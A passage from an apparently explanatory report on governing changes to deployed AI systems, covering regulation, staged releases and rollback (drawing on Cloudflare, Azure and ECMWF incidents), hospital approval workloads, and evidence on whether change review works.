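The definition doesn't specify who makes the change, so it can cover changes made by suppliers. If a supplier replaces the hosted model inside a high-risk system, the system itself has changed, and this could well be a substantial modification if it affects compliance. A scanner or laboratory feed is usually outside the AI system. New scanner software changes what the AI receives, but the more natural reading of "change to an AI system" seems to exclude it. Under that reading, an upstream change can make the AI much less accurate without requiring a new assessment.

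The hospital would have some duties of its own. Article 26 requires users of a high-risk system to monitor it and, as far as they control the input data, to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital that chooses when to upgrade its scanners has at least some control over the input data. It could also take on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it substantially modified the system.

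None of this binds anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The later date is more likely to apply to AI in medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 43 is in section 5, but it has little practical effect until the requirements in section 2 apply.

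### Model-risk guidance for American banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models used by banks. The new guidance makes a bank responsible for any model it uses, wherever the model came from. Its principles apply to data, parameter values and complete models from outside suppliers, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The bank should continue to monitor whether a supplier's model is accurate and suits its purpose.

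The guidance therefore covers a fraud filter that depends on a purchased data feed, and the bank should look for changes to the feed. But the guidance doesn't list which changes require a new validation, so the bank decides based on how important the model is and what the monitoring shows.

The guidance is also weak because regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It also excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. A bank whose customer assistant runs on a hosted model therefore has to devise its own controls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to issue a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In June,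 The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described that request as a plan.

| | FDA | EU AI Act | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The device's manufacturer | The provider, or a user who substantially modifies the system | The bank |
| What triggers the duty | A change to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | No fixed trigger; the bank judges |
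| Does a third party's upstream change count? | A scanner update alone does not, but the manufacturer's response to it may | Probably, if it replaces a model inside the system; probably not, if it alters a scanner or feed outside it | Yes, for suppliers' data and models, except generative and agentic AI |
| Legal force | The guidance is advisory, but the law behind it is binding | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Advisory |

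A hospital that follows the first two sets of rules could still upgrade a scanner without anyone having to approve the effect on its AI. It needs its own rule requiring that approval, and the bank guidance is the better template because it starts from whoever relies on the output.

### An approval table

The table below applies to changes that are not replacements in kind. If people disagree about the hazard level, they should use the higher one.

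| Hazard | Example | Who approves | Approval in advance | Longest temporary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a mistake would soon show and is easy to undo | A new model version for an assistant that drafts letters, which a doctor reads before signing | The owner of the entry, after a colleague has checked the tests | Yes, for any update that passes the stored test cases | 30 days |
| Medium: a mistake could harm someone, but a person checks each case independently | New scanner software in a screening programme where two people also read every image | The head of the service, with written advice from someone outside the team | Yes, for named changes with numerical pass marks | 14 days |
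| High: a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone notices | A new hosted model for an assistant whose dose answers nurses use directly | The medical director, with written advice from a pharmacist and a specialist in the AI system, and a written answer to any objection | Only for narrow changes within the tested limits, never for a new model | 72 hours, with a pharmacist checking every dose |

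## Introducing a change in stages and reversing it

A change can pass review and testing and still go wrong in live use. An operator can limit the harm by trying the change on a few cases first and keeping a quick way to restore the version that worked. The internet company Cloudflare took these precautions with its software but not with the file that fed one of its machine-learning models. In November 2025, a bad copy of that file made many websites unreachable, on and off, for about three hours.

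### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and filtering out attacks. For each request, a model estimates whether a person or a program (a "bot") sent it. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a score of 1 means almost certainly a bot, 99 means almost certainly a person, and anything below 30 suggests a bot. Website owners can write rules that use the score, for example to block every request that scores below 30.

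The model needs a "feature file" that lists which traits of a request to take into account. According to Cloudflare (2025), a program built a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. To build the file, the program queried a database for the columns of a table, without specifying which database the table was in. This worked as long as the program could see only one database. At 11:05 UTC, engineers introduced a permissions change that let users also see the underlying copies of their tables. The query then returned duplicate rows, and the file grew.

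The software that reads the file had room for 200 features, and the model used about 60. The bad file contained more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, and the company doesn't explain the difference.

Customers had different problems because Cloudflare was moving them from an old version of its proxy, the program that handles each request, to a new one. The new version crashed on the oversized file, and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. A zero is supposed to mean that the model has not scored the request, but a rule that blocks scores below 30 also blocks zero. Websites on the old version with such rules blocked real people, while those that didn't use the score were unaffected.

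| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers introduce the permissions change |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem, and staff start to investigate a minute later |
| 13:05 | Staff switch two affected services to an older proxy version, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger and start work on restoring an old one |
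| 14:24 | Staff stop the production of new files and confirm that an old file works |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place across the network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | The last affected services return to normal |

Cloudflare detected the problem within three minutes but took about two more hours to find the cause. Staff at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to fail at the same time. The network also kept recovering by itself, which is unusual for an internal error.

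It recovered because engineers were updating the database gradually. Each new file came from one part of the database, and the file was bad only if that part already had the new permissions. If a share *p* of the database had them, and each run picked a part at random, a new file was bad with probability *p*. The chance that the network would switch between working and failing at the next file was

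2*p*(1 − *p*).

The chance that one file is good and the other bad in a consecutive pair is 50% when half the database has the new permissions and 18% when nine tenths has them. Once the whole database had them, every file was bad and the failure became constant.

Updating the database gradually is good practice, but it did little to protect the model's users, because each bad file went to the whole network. Halfway through the update, all the customers who depended on the file had trouble about half the time. If each customer had depended on a separate part of the database, half of them would have had constant trouble, which would have been much easier to recognise. An operator whose AI system fails intermittently should therefore ask its suppliers whether they are partway through releasing a change.

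To end the outage, staff stopped the program that made the files, put an old file into the distribution queue by hand and restarted the proxy. The recovery caused another problem, because a backlog of people trying to log in overloaded Cloudflare's control panel from 14:40 to 15:30.

### What each safeguard would have done

**Input checks.** The limit of 200 features was a check of a kind, but it was there to save memory, and the new proxy crashed when a file exceeded it. A file with 60 features and 60 duplicates would have passed. The program that wrote the file was a better place for a check. It could have blocked any file in which a feature appeared twice or the number of features differed from the number the model used. The network would then have continued with the previous file.

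**Release to a small share of traffic.** Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), explains that the company released new software first to its own employees and then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with free customers. But it sent configuration, including the feature file, everywhere within seconds. If Cloudflare had sent each file to 1% of traffic and waited two minutes, the harm from a bad file would have been equivalent to 0.02 minutes of complete outage, compared with up to 182 minutes between 11:28 and 14:30.

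**Automatic stop conditions.** Before releasing software, each Cloudflare team had to define which measurements would count as failure and how to respond. If a step failed, the system automatically restored the old version. The feature file needed at least two such conditions. A limit on the error rate would have caught the crashes in the new proxy, but the old proxy produced no errors, so it needed a limit on the share of requests that scored zero. The stop would also have had to block the next file, because another bad one could have arrived within five minutes of the return to a good one.

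Stop conditions can also halt good releases. If a harmless change has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, it will fail at least one about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Staff who see that many false alarms will soon start to override them. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5%, each check needs a rate of about 0.5%, which means waiting for more cases or accepting that small problems will get through.

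Staff can **run the old and new versions side by side** on the same inputs and let only the old version's outputs take effect. In November, a spare copy of each proxy could have loaded the new file and scored a sample of real requests. One copy would have crashed and the other would have returned only zeros, and no visitor would have noticed. This is the only safeguard here that tests a change on live traffic without exposing anyone to it. If the AI system can send letters or make bookings, staff must disconnect the new copy from those tools, or patients will get duplicate letters and bookings.

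Cloudflare had an earlier working file to return to, but installing it took 53 minutes after staff identified the trigger. If each machine had kept its last working file and reverted to it whenever a new one failed to load, most customers would probably not have noticed the fault.

If no good file is available, the software needs a safe default that lets it keep running. Cloudflare concluded that it should have let the traffic through, even though bot detection would have been less accurate. For most websites this is clearly better than an error page, though a shop selling concert tickets might rather close for an hour than sell everything to bots. The old proxy's default of zero was bad because it looked like a very low score. Recording a missing score as zero would be worse in a hospital's kidney-injury alert, because the patient would look healthy. The screen should show "no score", and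 the ward should go back to checking creatinine itself.

### A fault that passed every stage

Three weeks before Cloudflare's outage, a similar Microsoft service failed worldwide even though it had staged release, automatic health checks and a stored last-good version. In *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain that on 29 October an incompatible set of customer settings passed the check at every stage. The system had already saved these settings as its new last-good version when a background task cleared away old data and triggered the crash. Each server then had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

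Microsoft now makes its servers finish all the processing before they report success, and staff can return to any earlier saved version. It also developed Food Taster, a separate process on every server that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic. Food Taster can detect settings that cause a crash, but not a file that loads properly and produces wrong scores, which is the more likely failure for an AI system.

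The main lesson for other operators is to make each stage long enough for the slowest failure they can foresee to appear. A hospital should run the first stage for at least a week, because staff and patients differ on weekends. It should also keep the last version known to work until the new one has been in full use for some time.

### A staged release in a hospital

Cloudflare can learn a lot from 1% of its traffic because it handles billions of requests a day, and 1% of even one billion is about 7,000 requests a minute. A hospital whose drug-dose assistant answers 2,000 questions a month learns much less from a small trial. If it has 20 wards that ask equally often, a week's trial on one ward covers only about 23 questions. Even if all 23 answers are safe, the true rate of dangerous answers could be as high as 12%. Running the new model in the background for the whole hospital would cover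 about 467 questions in the same week. If none of those answers are dangerous, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%, and nobody has acted on an answer from the new model.

A small operator should therefore start by running the two models side by side. A pharmacist can save time by first reading the pairs of answers in which the doses differ, then a sample of the rest in case both models are wrong. The trial on a few wards is still necessary, because a background test doesn't show how nurses react to the new answers. The 28 days that the hospital allowed for introducing a new model might look like this:

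| Days | Who sees the new model's answers | Questions answered | Return to the old model if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Only the pharmacist | About 467 | The new model gives a dangerous answer |
| 8–14 | One ward, with a pharmacist checking each dose before use | About 23 | A check finds a dangerous answer, or nurses misread the new layout |
| 15–21 | Five wards, with the same checks | About 117 | Same as above |
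| 22–28 | All wards, with checks on children's doses and a sample of the rest | About 467 | Same as above, or the daily test questions get worse |

The old model has to remain available throughout. If its supplier will retire it on 30 June, the hospital should start by the end of May, and preferably earlier in case it has to stop and repeat a stage.

### When a change can't wait for a review

Cloudflare refreshes the feature file so often because attackers change their methods quickly. A file every five minutes makes 288 a day, and if a person spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 48 hours of work a day. So people can't review the files, but they can review the pipeline that produces them. This means the program that writes the file, the query, the database permissions and the limits in the software that reads it. The review would approve in advance any file that met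 conditions such as these:

- It contains exactly the features on the approved list, once each.
- A spare copy of each proxy version can load it.
- On a stored sample of requests, the scores change by less than an agreed amount.
- It causes no rise in errors or zero scores at 1% of traffic.

A file that failed any of the conditions would stay out of use until somebody looked at it. Changes to the pipeline, including to the conditions, would need an ordinary review.

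The speed of the files was only part of the problem on 18 November. The urgent part of the system failed because of a change to database permissions, which was part of longer-term work on security and reliability and could have waited a day. A reviewer with a list of the programs that used the database, and of the assumptions built into each, could have asked whether any of them depended on the database showing a single copy of each table.

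Cloudflare itself concluded that it is "rarely necessary" to release a change to its whole network almost instantly. If each file spent one minute at 1% of traffic and another at 10%, it would reach the rest of the network only two minutes later. Tiwari and colleagues report that Microsoft releases its attack signatures and lists of suspicious addresses daily, in stages that include more than 12 hours of waiting. Customers' own settings used to reach Microsoft's whole network in five to ten minutes, but after the October outages Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes. The two companies' products differ, so 12 hours might be too slow for bot detection, but releasing a file every five minutes is still partly Cloudflare's choice.

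### The second outage and the repairs

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished the repairs. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were increasing how much of each request its security filter could inspect, to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a popular web framework. They released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off, using the system that changes the whole network within seconds. Turning it off triggered an error that had been in the old proxy for years, and websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic failed for 25 minutes.

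Even turning off a test tool may need to be done in stages. Before the December 5 Cloudflare outage, engineers turned one off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule, and followed the standard procedure. The switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) defends kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. Operators should therefore test both the off switch and the return to the old version on each type of component before an emergency.

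By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the repairs that it said would have prevented both outages. Most of its configuration changes now go out in stages, with automatic monitoring and rollback. If a machine can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, and if there is no old one, it lets traffic through. The company predicts that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security controls had kept staff from the tools they needed, so more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April to practise using backup routes into its systems.

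### How ECMWF prepares its users for an upgrade

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies data to weather services and companies, and lets them test upgrades in advance. Its main forecasting system, the IFS, calculates the weather from the laws of physics. Each forecast starts from an "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with the physics model. Many AI forecasting models take this analysis as their input, so an upgrade to the IFS is an upstream change for them.

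ECMWF learned in 2025 that changes to its forecasting system, the IFS, can disrupt its own AI model, the AIFS, which entered service that February. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes "rain pox", blobs of rain that the AIFS forecast far from any real weather system. A new version of the IFS had changed the soil moisture in the analysis. Rain makes soil wet, but the AIFS had also learned the reverse relationship in training and forecast rain because the soil was wet.

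ECMWF (2025) made an emergency correction to the IFS soil moisture on 14 May and later apologised for not telling users sooner. It also retrained the AIFS and, according to a note on its list of known problems, cut the weight of soil moisture in training by a factor of 100. The corrected model came out on 27 August (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). The AI model failed after a change to its input even though ECMWF ran both systems.

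For the next major upgrade, Cycle 50r1, ECMWF ran the old and new systems in parallel from 19 February 2026 and switched to the new one on 12 May, 82 days later. During that time users could receive test data from the new system, marked with a different version number so that nobody would confuse it with real forecasts. ECMWF told all users of its real-time data to test, and those with access to the test system could mark each of their data feeds "Ready to migrate". If they didn't, ECMWF made only the mandatory changes to their settings and upgraded them anyway. Its last reminder, *Confirmation*, warned that the upgrade could "critically impact your processing chains".

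*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes how ECMWF ran five AI models on two months of data from both the old and the new system. The upgrade made the physics forecasts more accurate, but three of the AI models, GraphCast, Aurora and the AIFS, got worse. The other two, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, did about as well as before. A user who only checked that the files arrived and opened correctly would have missed the effect on the AI models.

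All three models that got worse had been given a last round of training, called fine-tuning, on recent IFS data, which had made them more accurate on the old analysis but also more dependent on its details. The average for the northern hemisphere did not show all of the damage. GraphCast's overall bias hardly changed, but its forecasts became colder over Russia and north-eastern Europe, possibly because the new IFS treats sea ice differently.

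ECMWF retrained the AIFS on five months of data from early versions of the new system. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. A final training step on the new data alone either overfitted those few months or failed to learn the new patterns. Mixing the new data with older data worked better. Even so, when each model was scored against its own starting analysis, the retrained AIFS had errors in near-surface Arctic temperatures up to 30% larger than those of the old AIFS on the old analysis. The retrained model did better than the old one when both used the new analysis, which is the relevant comparison because the old analysis would soon be unavailable.

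ECMWF released the new AIFS on the same day as the new IFS because it had found that the old AI model did worse on the new input. It also stopped running the four outside models, partly because of the upgrade and partly because they were out of date. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn other organisations that run AI models on ECMWF data to expect similar effects.

An outside user had less test data. Someone who began collecting it on 19 February would have had under three months' worth by the switch, with none from summer or autumn. ECMWF's archive held some earlier test data, but warned that they might contain errors. Test data from the new AIFS arrived only on 14 April, four weeks before the switch. This is enough to find out that a model has got worse, but may not be enough to retrain it. Users who can't retrain in time should arrange another forecast to fall back on, because ECMWF will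 upgrade whether they are ready or not. For the following upgrade, which changes the format of all its data, ECMWF's *Upcoming IFS and AIFS changes with user impacts* promised a longer test phase but no option to keep the old format.

### When there is no way back

A user who kept a copy of the old AIFS could still run it after 12 May, but ECMWF no longer produced the analysis that the old model had worked well with. In the earlier notation, going back to an old model restores *f*, the model, but not *g*, everything that happens before the data reaches it. If *g* changed, the operator needs the supplier to reverse the change, and a supplier with thousands of customers will rarely do so for one of them.

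Once the supplier retires the old model, the hospital with the drug-dose assistant needs a different fallback, such as a second supplier's model that has passed the same tests, or the printed dosing guideline. The hospital has to test this fallback while the old model still works.

When a clinic replaces a scanner, the dealer may take the old one away the same afternoon. A laboratory that is changing its creatinine method can run both methods on the same blood samples for two weeks and use the paired results to work out a correction. A screening programme can't do this, because it should not X-ray a woman twice to compare machines. It can replace one scanner first and compare the AI's scores with those from the remaining old scanners, allowing for differences between the women who attend each site. The clinic should keep the old scanner until this comparison is finished, even if it has to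 pay for an extra month.

**Reversing a change doesn't undo actions already taken on the outputs.** In November, restoring the feature file didn't help the visitors whom websites had already turned away. In Grampian, a rise in the AI's recall rate from 11% to 30% would have meant about 10 extra recalls a day if the programme had been acting on its results. Changing one scanner in five first would reduce this to about two a day. The programme could also hold each recall letter for two working days, so that staff could cancel it if an alarm went off. This would delay some cancer diagnoses by two days, so it makes sense only for a short time after a change. A nurse's page about failing kidneys can't be delayed, so changes to that alert need more testing beforehand.

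**The new version has altered stored data.** *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a clean-up program that the company introduced as part of its work to make changes safer. The program was supposed to remove internet addresses that customers no longer wanted, but because of an error in its request, it received a list of all customers' addresses and began to delete them. It worked through the list gradually, so when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of addresses. Restoring them took more than four hours. Customers could restore some blocks themselves, but about 300 had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, which staff had to rebuild.

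AI systems can also leave traces of a change after it is reversed. If the kidney-injury alert writes its scores into patients' records, the wrong scores will still be there after the hospital has gone back to the old version, and a second model may use them as inputs. Staff can use the system's log to find the affected records, but they also need a copy of the data from before the change.

Before each release, the owner should write down the last point at which the hospital can reverse the change, what would make reversal impossible, and what staff will do if a fault appears after that. Staff also have to undo whatever they improvised during a failure. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers, including whether anyone had set up new services or accounts "just for now" and whether there was a plan to remove them.

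## Judging whether the procedure works

A hospital that follows these steps will spend several hundred hours a year on them, and its staff will want to know whether the work prevents harm. Chemical plants have practised management of change (MOC) for decades, but researchers have mostly counted the accidents in which MOC failed, and those counts can't show how many accidents it prevented.

### Counting MOC failures among accidents

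In *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017) reviewed more than 1,000 accident cases from 1990 to 2015 in American, European, Japanese and German databases. They kept 630 that involved the management of process safety and assigned 1,633 causes to them. Failures in management of change accounted for 149 of these causes (9.1%), ranking sixth behind hazard analysis (17.7%), operating procedures (17.6%), employee participation, training and equipment maintenance.

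Nearly half of the 149 failures involved planned changes, such as raising the production rate. Another 31% involved changes after a breakdown, when staff were rushing to restart. Temporary changes accounted for 10%, and administrative or organisational changes for the rest.

An accident can have several causes, so the share of accidents that involved MOC may be higher than 9.1%. If each of the 149 failures belonged to a different accident, the share would be 24%. Piong and colleagues also repeat a claim that 80% of large incidents trace back to MOC failures, which they credit to *Why Sometimes May be Neglected Management of Change?* (Gambetti, Casalli and Chisari, 2013). Their own count gives a much lower share. A loose enough definition of an MOC failure could produce the 80% figure, because almost every accident follows some change.

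MOC is less prominent in a smaller American study. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) covers 79 serious incidents, some investigated by the CSB and others by the companies. Design and preventive maintenance lead its final ranking of nine factors, which does not include MOC. But the ranking draws only on the five most common factors at each of three severity levels, so it would omit a factor that ranked sixth at every level.

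The same study looked at almost 24,000 safety citations that OSHA issued to chemical companies. The MOC paragraph was among the five parts of the process safety regulation that inspectors cited most, but in cases with deaths, training replaced it in the top five. So inspectors often find faults in MOC, but citation counts don't measure how often those faults lead to an accident.

The counts also depend on how the analyst classifies each failure. Chevron's narrow reviews of new crudes, for example, could count as a failure of MOC, hazard analysis or both.

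### Why accident records can't show the benefit

Accident databases leave out the changes that a plant reviewed and then made safely, and the dangerous proposals that a reviewer stopped, because neither leads to an accident report. In IChemE's *Learning lessons from major incidents*, the safety engineer Andy Rushton remarks that success in process safety means being able to report "Nothing happened today".

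Suppose that 100 accidents followed a change, and investigators judge that 60 of those changes had a poor review. To learn whether poor reviews are dangerous, we also need to know how common they are among all changes. If *a* is the share of poor reviews among the accidents and *b* is their share among all changes, the accident rate after a poor review, divided by the rate after a good one, is

(*a*/*b*) / ((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

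| Poor reviews among all changes | Accident rate after a poor review, compared with a good one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 times as high |
| 60% | The same |
| 80% | Less than half as high |

The same 100 accidents are consistent with all three rows. The real value of *b* may well be high. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years of visiting sites for insurers and doubts that companies abuse any part of process safety more often than management of change, except perhaps permits to work. Most sites that insurers visit have not recently had an accident. If poor reviews are common at those sites too, finding one after an accident is weak evidence that it caused the accident.

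Even knowing *b* would not show whether the procedure works, because plants tend to review their most dangerous changes most carefully. Careful reviews could therefore be correlated with more accidents even if they help prevent them.

The same gap affects studies of how staff handle problems. In *Importance of indications of deviations for preventing incidents at Seveso sites*, Manuel, Spruijt and colleagues analysed 375 incidents at Dutch sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to find out whether staff had detected, diagnosed and responded to deviations. Such records can show where a response failed, but not how often staff noticed a deviation in time, because in those cases there was usually no incident to record.

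Trends are also hard to interpret. Piong and colleagues report that the share of accidents linked to MOC did not fall over 20 years. But Wood (2018), in *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, notes that accident analysis has moved from mechanical failures and emergency response towards wider influences, especially safety management. If investigators look harder for management failures, they will probably find more of them, even if plants have improved.

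Investigators also know the outcome, so a question that nobody asked looks obviously important after an explosion, though it may have been one of fifty that seemed equally reasonable beforehand. In *A (short) study on the impact of changes on industrial safety*, Le Coze and Perinet (2010) had a rare chance to compare the views from before and after an accident. In late 2009 they interviewed staff at a company with about 65 grain silos about recent changes and how these might affect safety. A few days before they were due to present their findings, rapeseed in one silo overheated and caught fire. Staff had not been checking its temperature as they should have.

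The company then asked for an investigation. Many of the changes from the first round of interviews turned out to have contributed strongly to the fire, although the researchers had described them in much less detail beforehand. This is encouraging for anyone who reviews changes, but it is one company, and the researchers were judging their own foresight. They had also expected managers to dispute findings that questioned their decisions, but after the fire there was almost no opposition.

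### The missing comparison

There appears to be no published study that compares accidents at similar plants with and without MOC, or at the same plants before and after they adopted it. The share of accidents that MOC prevents is therefore unknown.

Such a study would have to be enormous. Suppose a plant without MOC has a serious accident from a change once in 100 years on average, and MOC halves that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about

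(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

plant-years in each group. That means following 470 plants with MOC and 470 without it for ten years. In the United States, the second group would be breaking the law. Companies that adopt MOC voluntarily are also likely to maintain their equipment better, so a simple comparison would give MOC credit for other good habits.

A more realistic study would count small leaks, which are much more common. A company would introduce MOC at one site at a time, on randomly chosen dates. If leaks became less frequent at each site soon after MOC began there, that would be good evidence that MOC works. A hospital group could do the same with its AI systems and count wrong outputs.

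Without such studies, the case for MOC rests on individual accidents in which we can identify a question that nobody asked. At Equilon, a short calculation would have shown that the drum was still hot. Such cases are good evidence that a review can find a hazard in time, but not that reviews usually do. Shell used MOC to review the new catalyst at its Moerdijk plant, and the plant still exploded.

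### The contrary evidence from software

Software companies make far more changes than chemical plants do, and many have a change advisory board, a committee that approves changes before release. Surveys of software company staff are the best-known evidence against formal approval.

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analysed more than 9,200 responses from technical staff in 110 countries. (DevOps is a movement to get programmers and the people who run their software to work together.) Teams released software more slowly when an outside body had to approve changes, and this approval had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Teams whose members reviewed each other's work did better.

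Some of the same researchers continued this work as DORA, a research programme now part of Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) sorted respondents into low, medium, high and elite performers by four measures: how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure, and what share of their changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

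DORA also suggests how approval could cause harm. If approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release many at once. A large release does more damage when it fails, and the change responsible is harder to find. The survey data supported this explanation.

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on the 2019 results. It warns that people far from a change may not understand its implications, and recommends review by colleagues, automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes.

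These findings deserve to be taken seriously, but there are several reasons not to read too much into them.

Three of the four measures of "low performance" are about speed. Waiting for approval takes time, so some link between approval and low performance is almost inevitable. The figure of 2.6 therefore does not mean that failures were 2.6 times as common.

The survey also collected its responses at one point in time, so it can't show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. Suppose a company's failure rate was 30%, and a new approval board brought it down to 20%. If companies without boards also have a rate of 20%, a survey taken afterwards would find no difference, even though the board had prevented a third of the failures.

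Respondents estimated their own failure rate by choosing one of six bands, the best of which was 0% to 15%, so an improvement from 12% to 4% would not have changed the answer. Release size can also affect the reported rate. If each small change has a 2% chance of causing a fault, a release of 20 changes has a 33% chance of containing at least one fault (1 − 0.98²⁰). If respondents counted each release as one change, a team with a board and large releases could have the same failure rate as other teams while making fewer mistakes per change.

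In 2014, the failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice that Puppet Labs studied, including automated testing. Few programmers would call testing useless, so the survey was probably poor at detecting what reduces failures. If so, its result for approval boards is weak evidence too.

DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the survey mostly reached people who already knew about DevOps. In the 2019 analysis, the link between approval and performance was statistically significant at the 5% level, while most of the other links were significant at the stricter 0.1% level.

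### Whether the result applies to hazard review

The surveys asked who approved a change, but not whether anyone had looked for ways it could cause harm. A board that reads forty requests in an hour and a team that spends two hours on one laboratory feed are both "formal" processes, but the team's review is closer to the peer review that DORA recommends, because the team's members know the work.

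*Management Practices for Software*, a set of notes on a 2018 book by DORA's researchers, reports that requiring approval only for risky changes had no significant correlation with performance. Teams that used review by colleagues did better, but so did teams with no approval process. The data don't count against sorting changes by risk, but they don't show that it helps.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. A bad software release often interrupts service for no more than an hour, but a wrong dose can do permanent harm, so it makes sense to accept slower changes where doses are involved.

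The point about large releases still applies to AI operators. A hospital that pins a model and postpones every update may have to take a year's changes at once when the supplier retires the old version. It should record how long each change waits for a decision and treat a long wait as a hazard.

The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence against sending every change to a distant committee, but they provide very little evidence about whether a hazard review by the right people works.

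### How much work it takes

Suppose a hospital's AI systems have 60 dependencies and each changes once a month, for a total of 720 changes a year. Triaging each change for ten minutes takes 120 hours. If 2% of the changes need a full review and each review takes 20 hours of staff time, the reviews add about 288 hours. The total is about 408 hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working year.

The share that needs a full review has by far the largest effect. If it is *r*, the total in hours is

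720 × (1/6 + 20*r*).

| Share needing full review | Full reviews a year | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 14 | 408 |
| 5% | 36 | 840 |
| 10% | 72 | 1,560 |

At 10%, the work takes almost all of one person's working time. These totals leave out short reviews, which would add 288 hours if a fifth of the changes need one and two people spend an hour on each.

They also leave out the triggers for accumulated change, which would add many hours of work here. A rule that requires a full review after five smaller changes would apply to every sixth change. With monthly changes, each dependency would need two full reviews a year, or 120 reviews and 2,400 hours in total. Few hospitals could spare that much time. This hospital could keep the rule for the ten dependencies that could do the most harm, which would take 400 hours. For the others, it could rerun the stored test cases once a year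 and compare the results with the original baseline.

Suppose the hospital has set aside 600 hours and triage takes 120 of them. The remaining 480 hours are enough for 24 full reviews at 20 hours each, which is plenty if 14 changes need one. If 72 do, the staff can either leave 48 without a review or spend under seven hours on each.

Delays begin well before the hours run out. If reviews arrive at random and vary a lot in length, the average wait before a review starts is roughly

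*W* = *S* × *u*/(1 − *u*),

where *S* is the average length of a review and *u* is the share of the reviewers' time that is already taken. With 20-hour reviews by one team, the wait is 20 working hours if the team is busy half the time and 180 working hours, more than four weeks, if it is busy 90% of the time. In a plant, the change waits too. An upstream change often takes effect on the supplier's date, so the hospital may be using it for a month before anyone starts to review it.

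Overloaded staff also find ways around the queue. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), based on a separate survey from DORA's, describes a group of companies with both many formal approvals and a lot of automation. Respondents there said that people often approved changes without proper thought and that teams regularly bypassed the process without consequences. (The survey's score for "effectiveness" is less useful, because it gives credit for short waits and single approvals, so companies with lighter approval score better partly by definition.)

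In a hospital, the easiest way to avoid the review queue is to call a change a replacement in kind. The share of changes that get a full review might then fall from 10% to 2%, and a manager could mistake this for progress.

Reducing the number of changes is usually better than hurrying the reviews. The hospital could drop dependencies it hardly uses, or use software to compare hashes and close the cases where nothing has changed. It could also take updates every three months, which would cut the number of changes from 720 to 240. But each update would then contain three months of changes, and more of the updates would need a full review.

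### What an auditor can measure

Because serious harm is rare, an auditor has to rely mainly on measures of how the procedure is running. Any of these measures can mislead once people's reputations depend on it. DORA quotes Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

| Measure | What may be wrong | How people can game it | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
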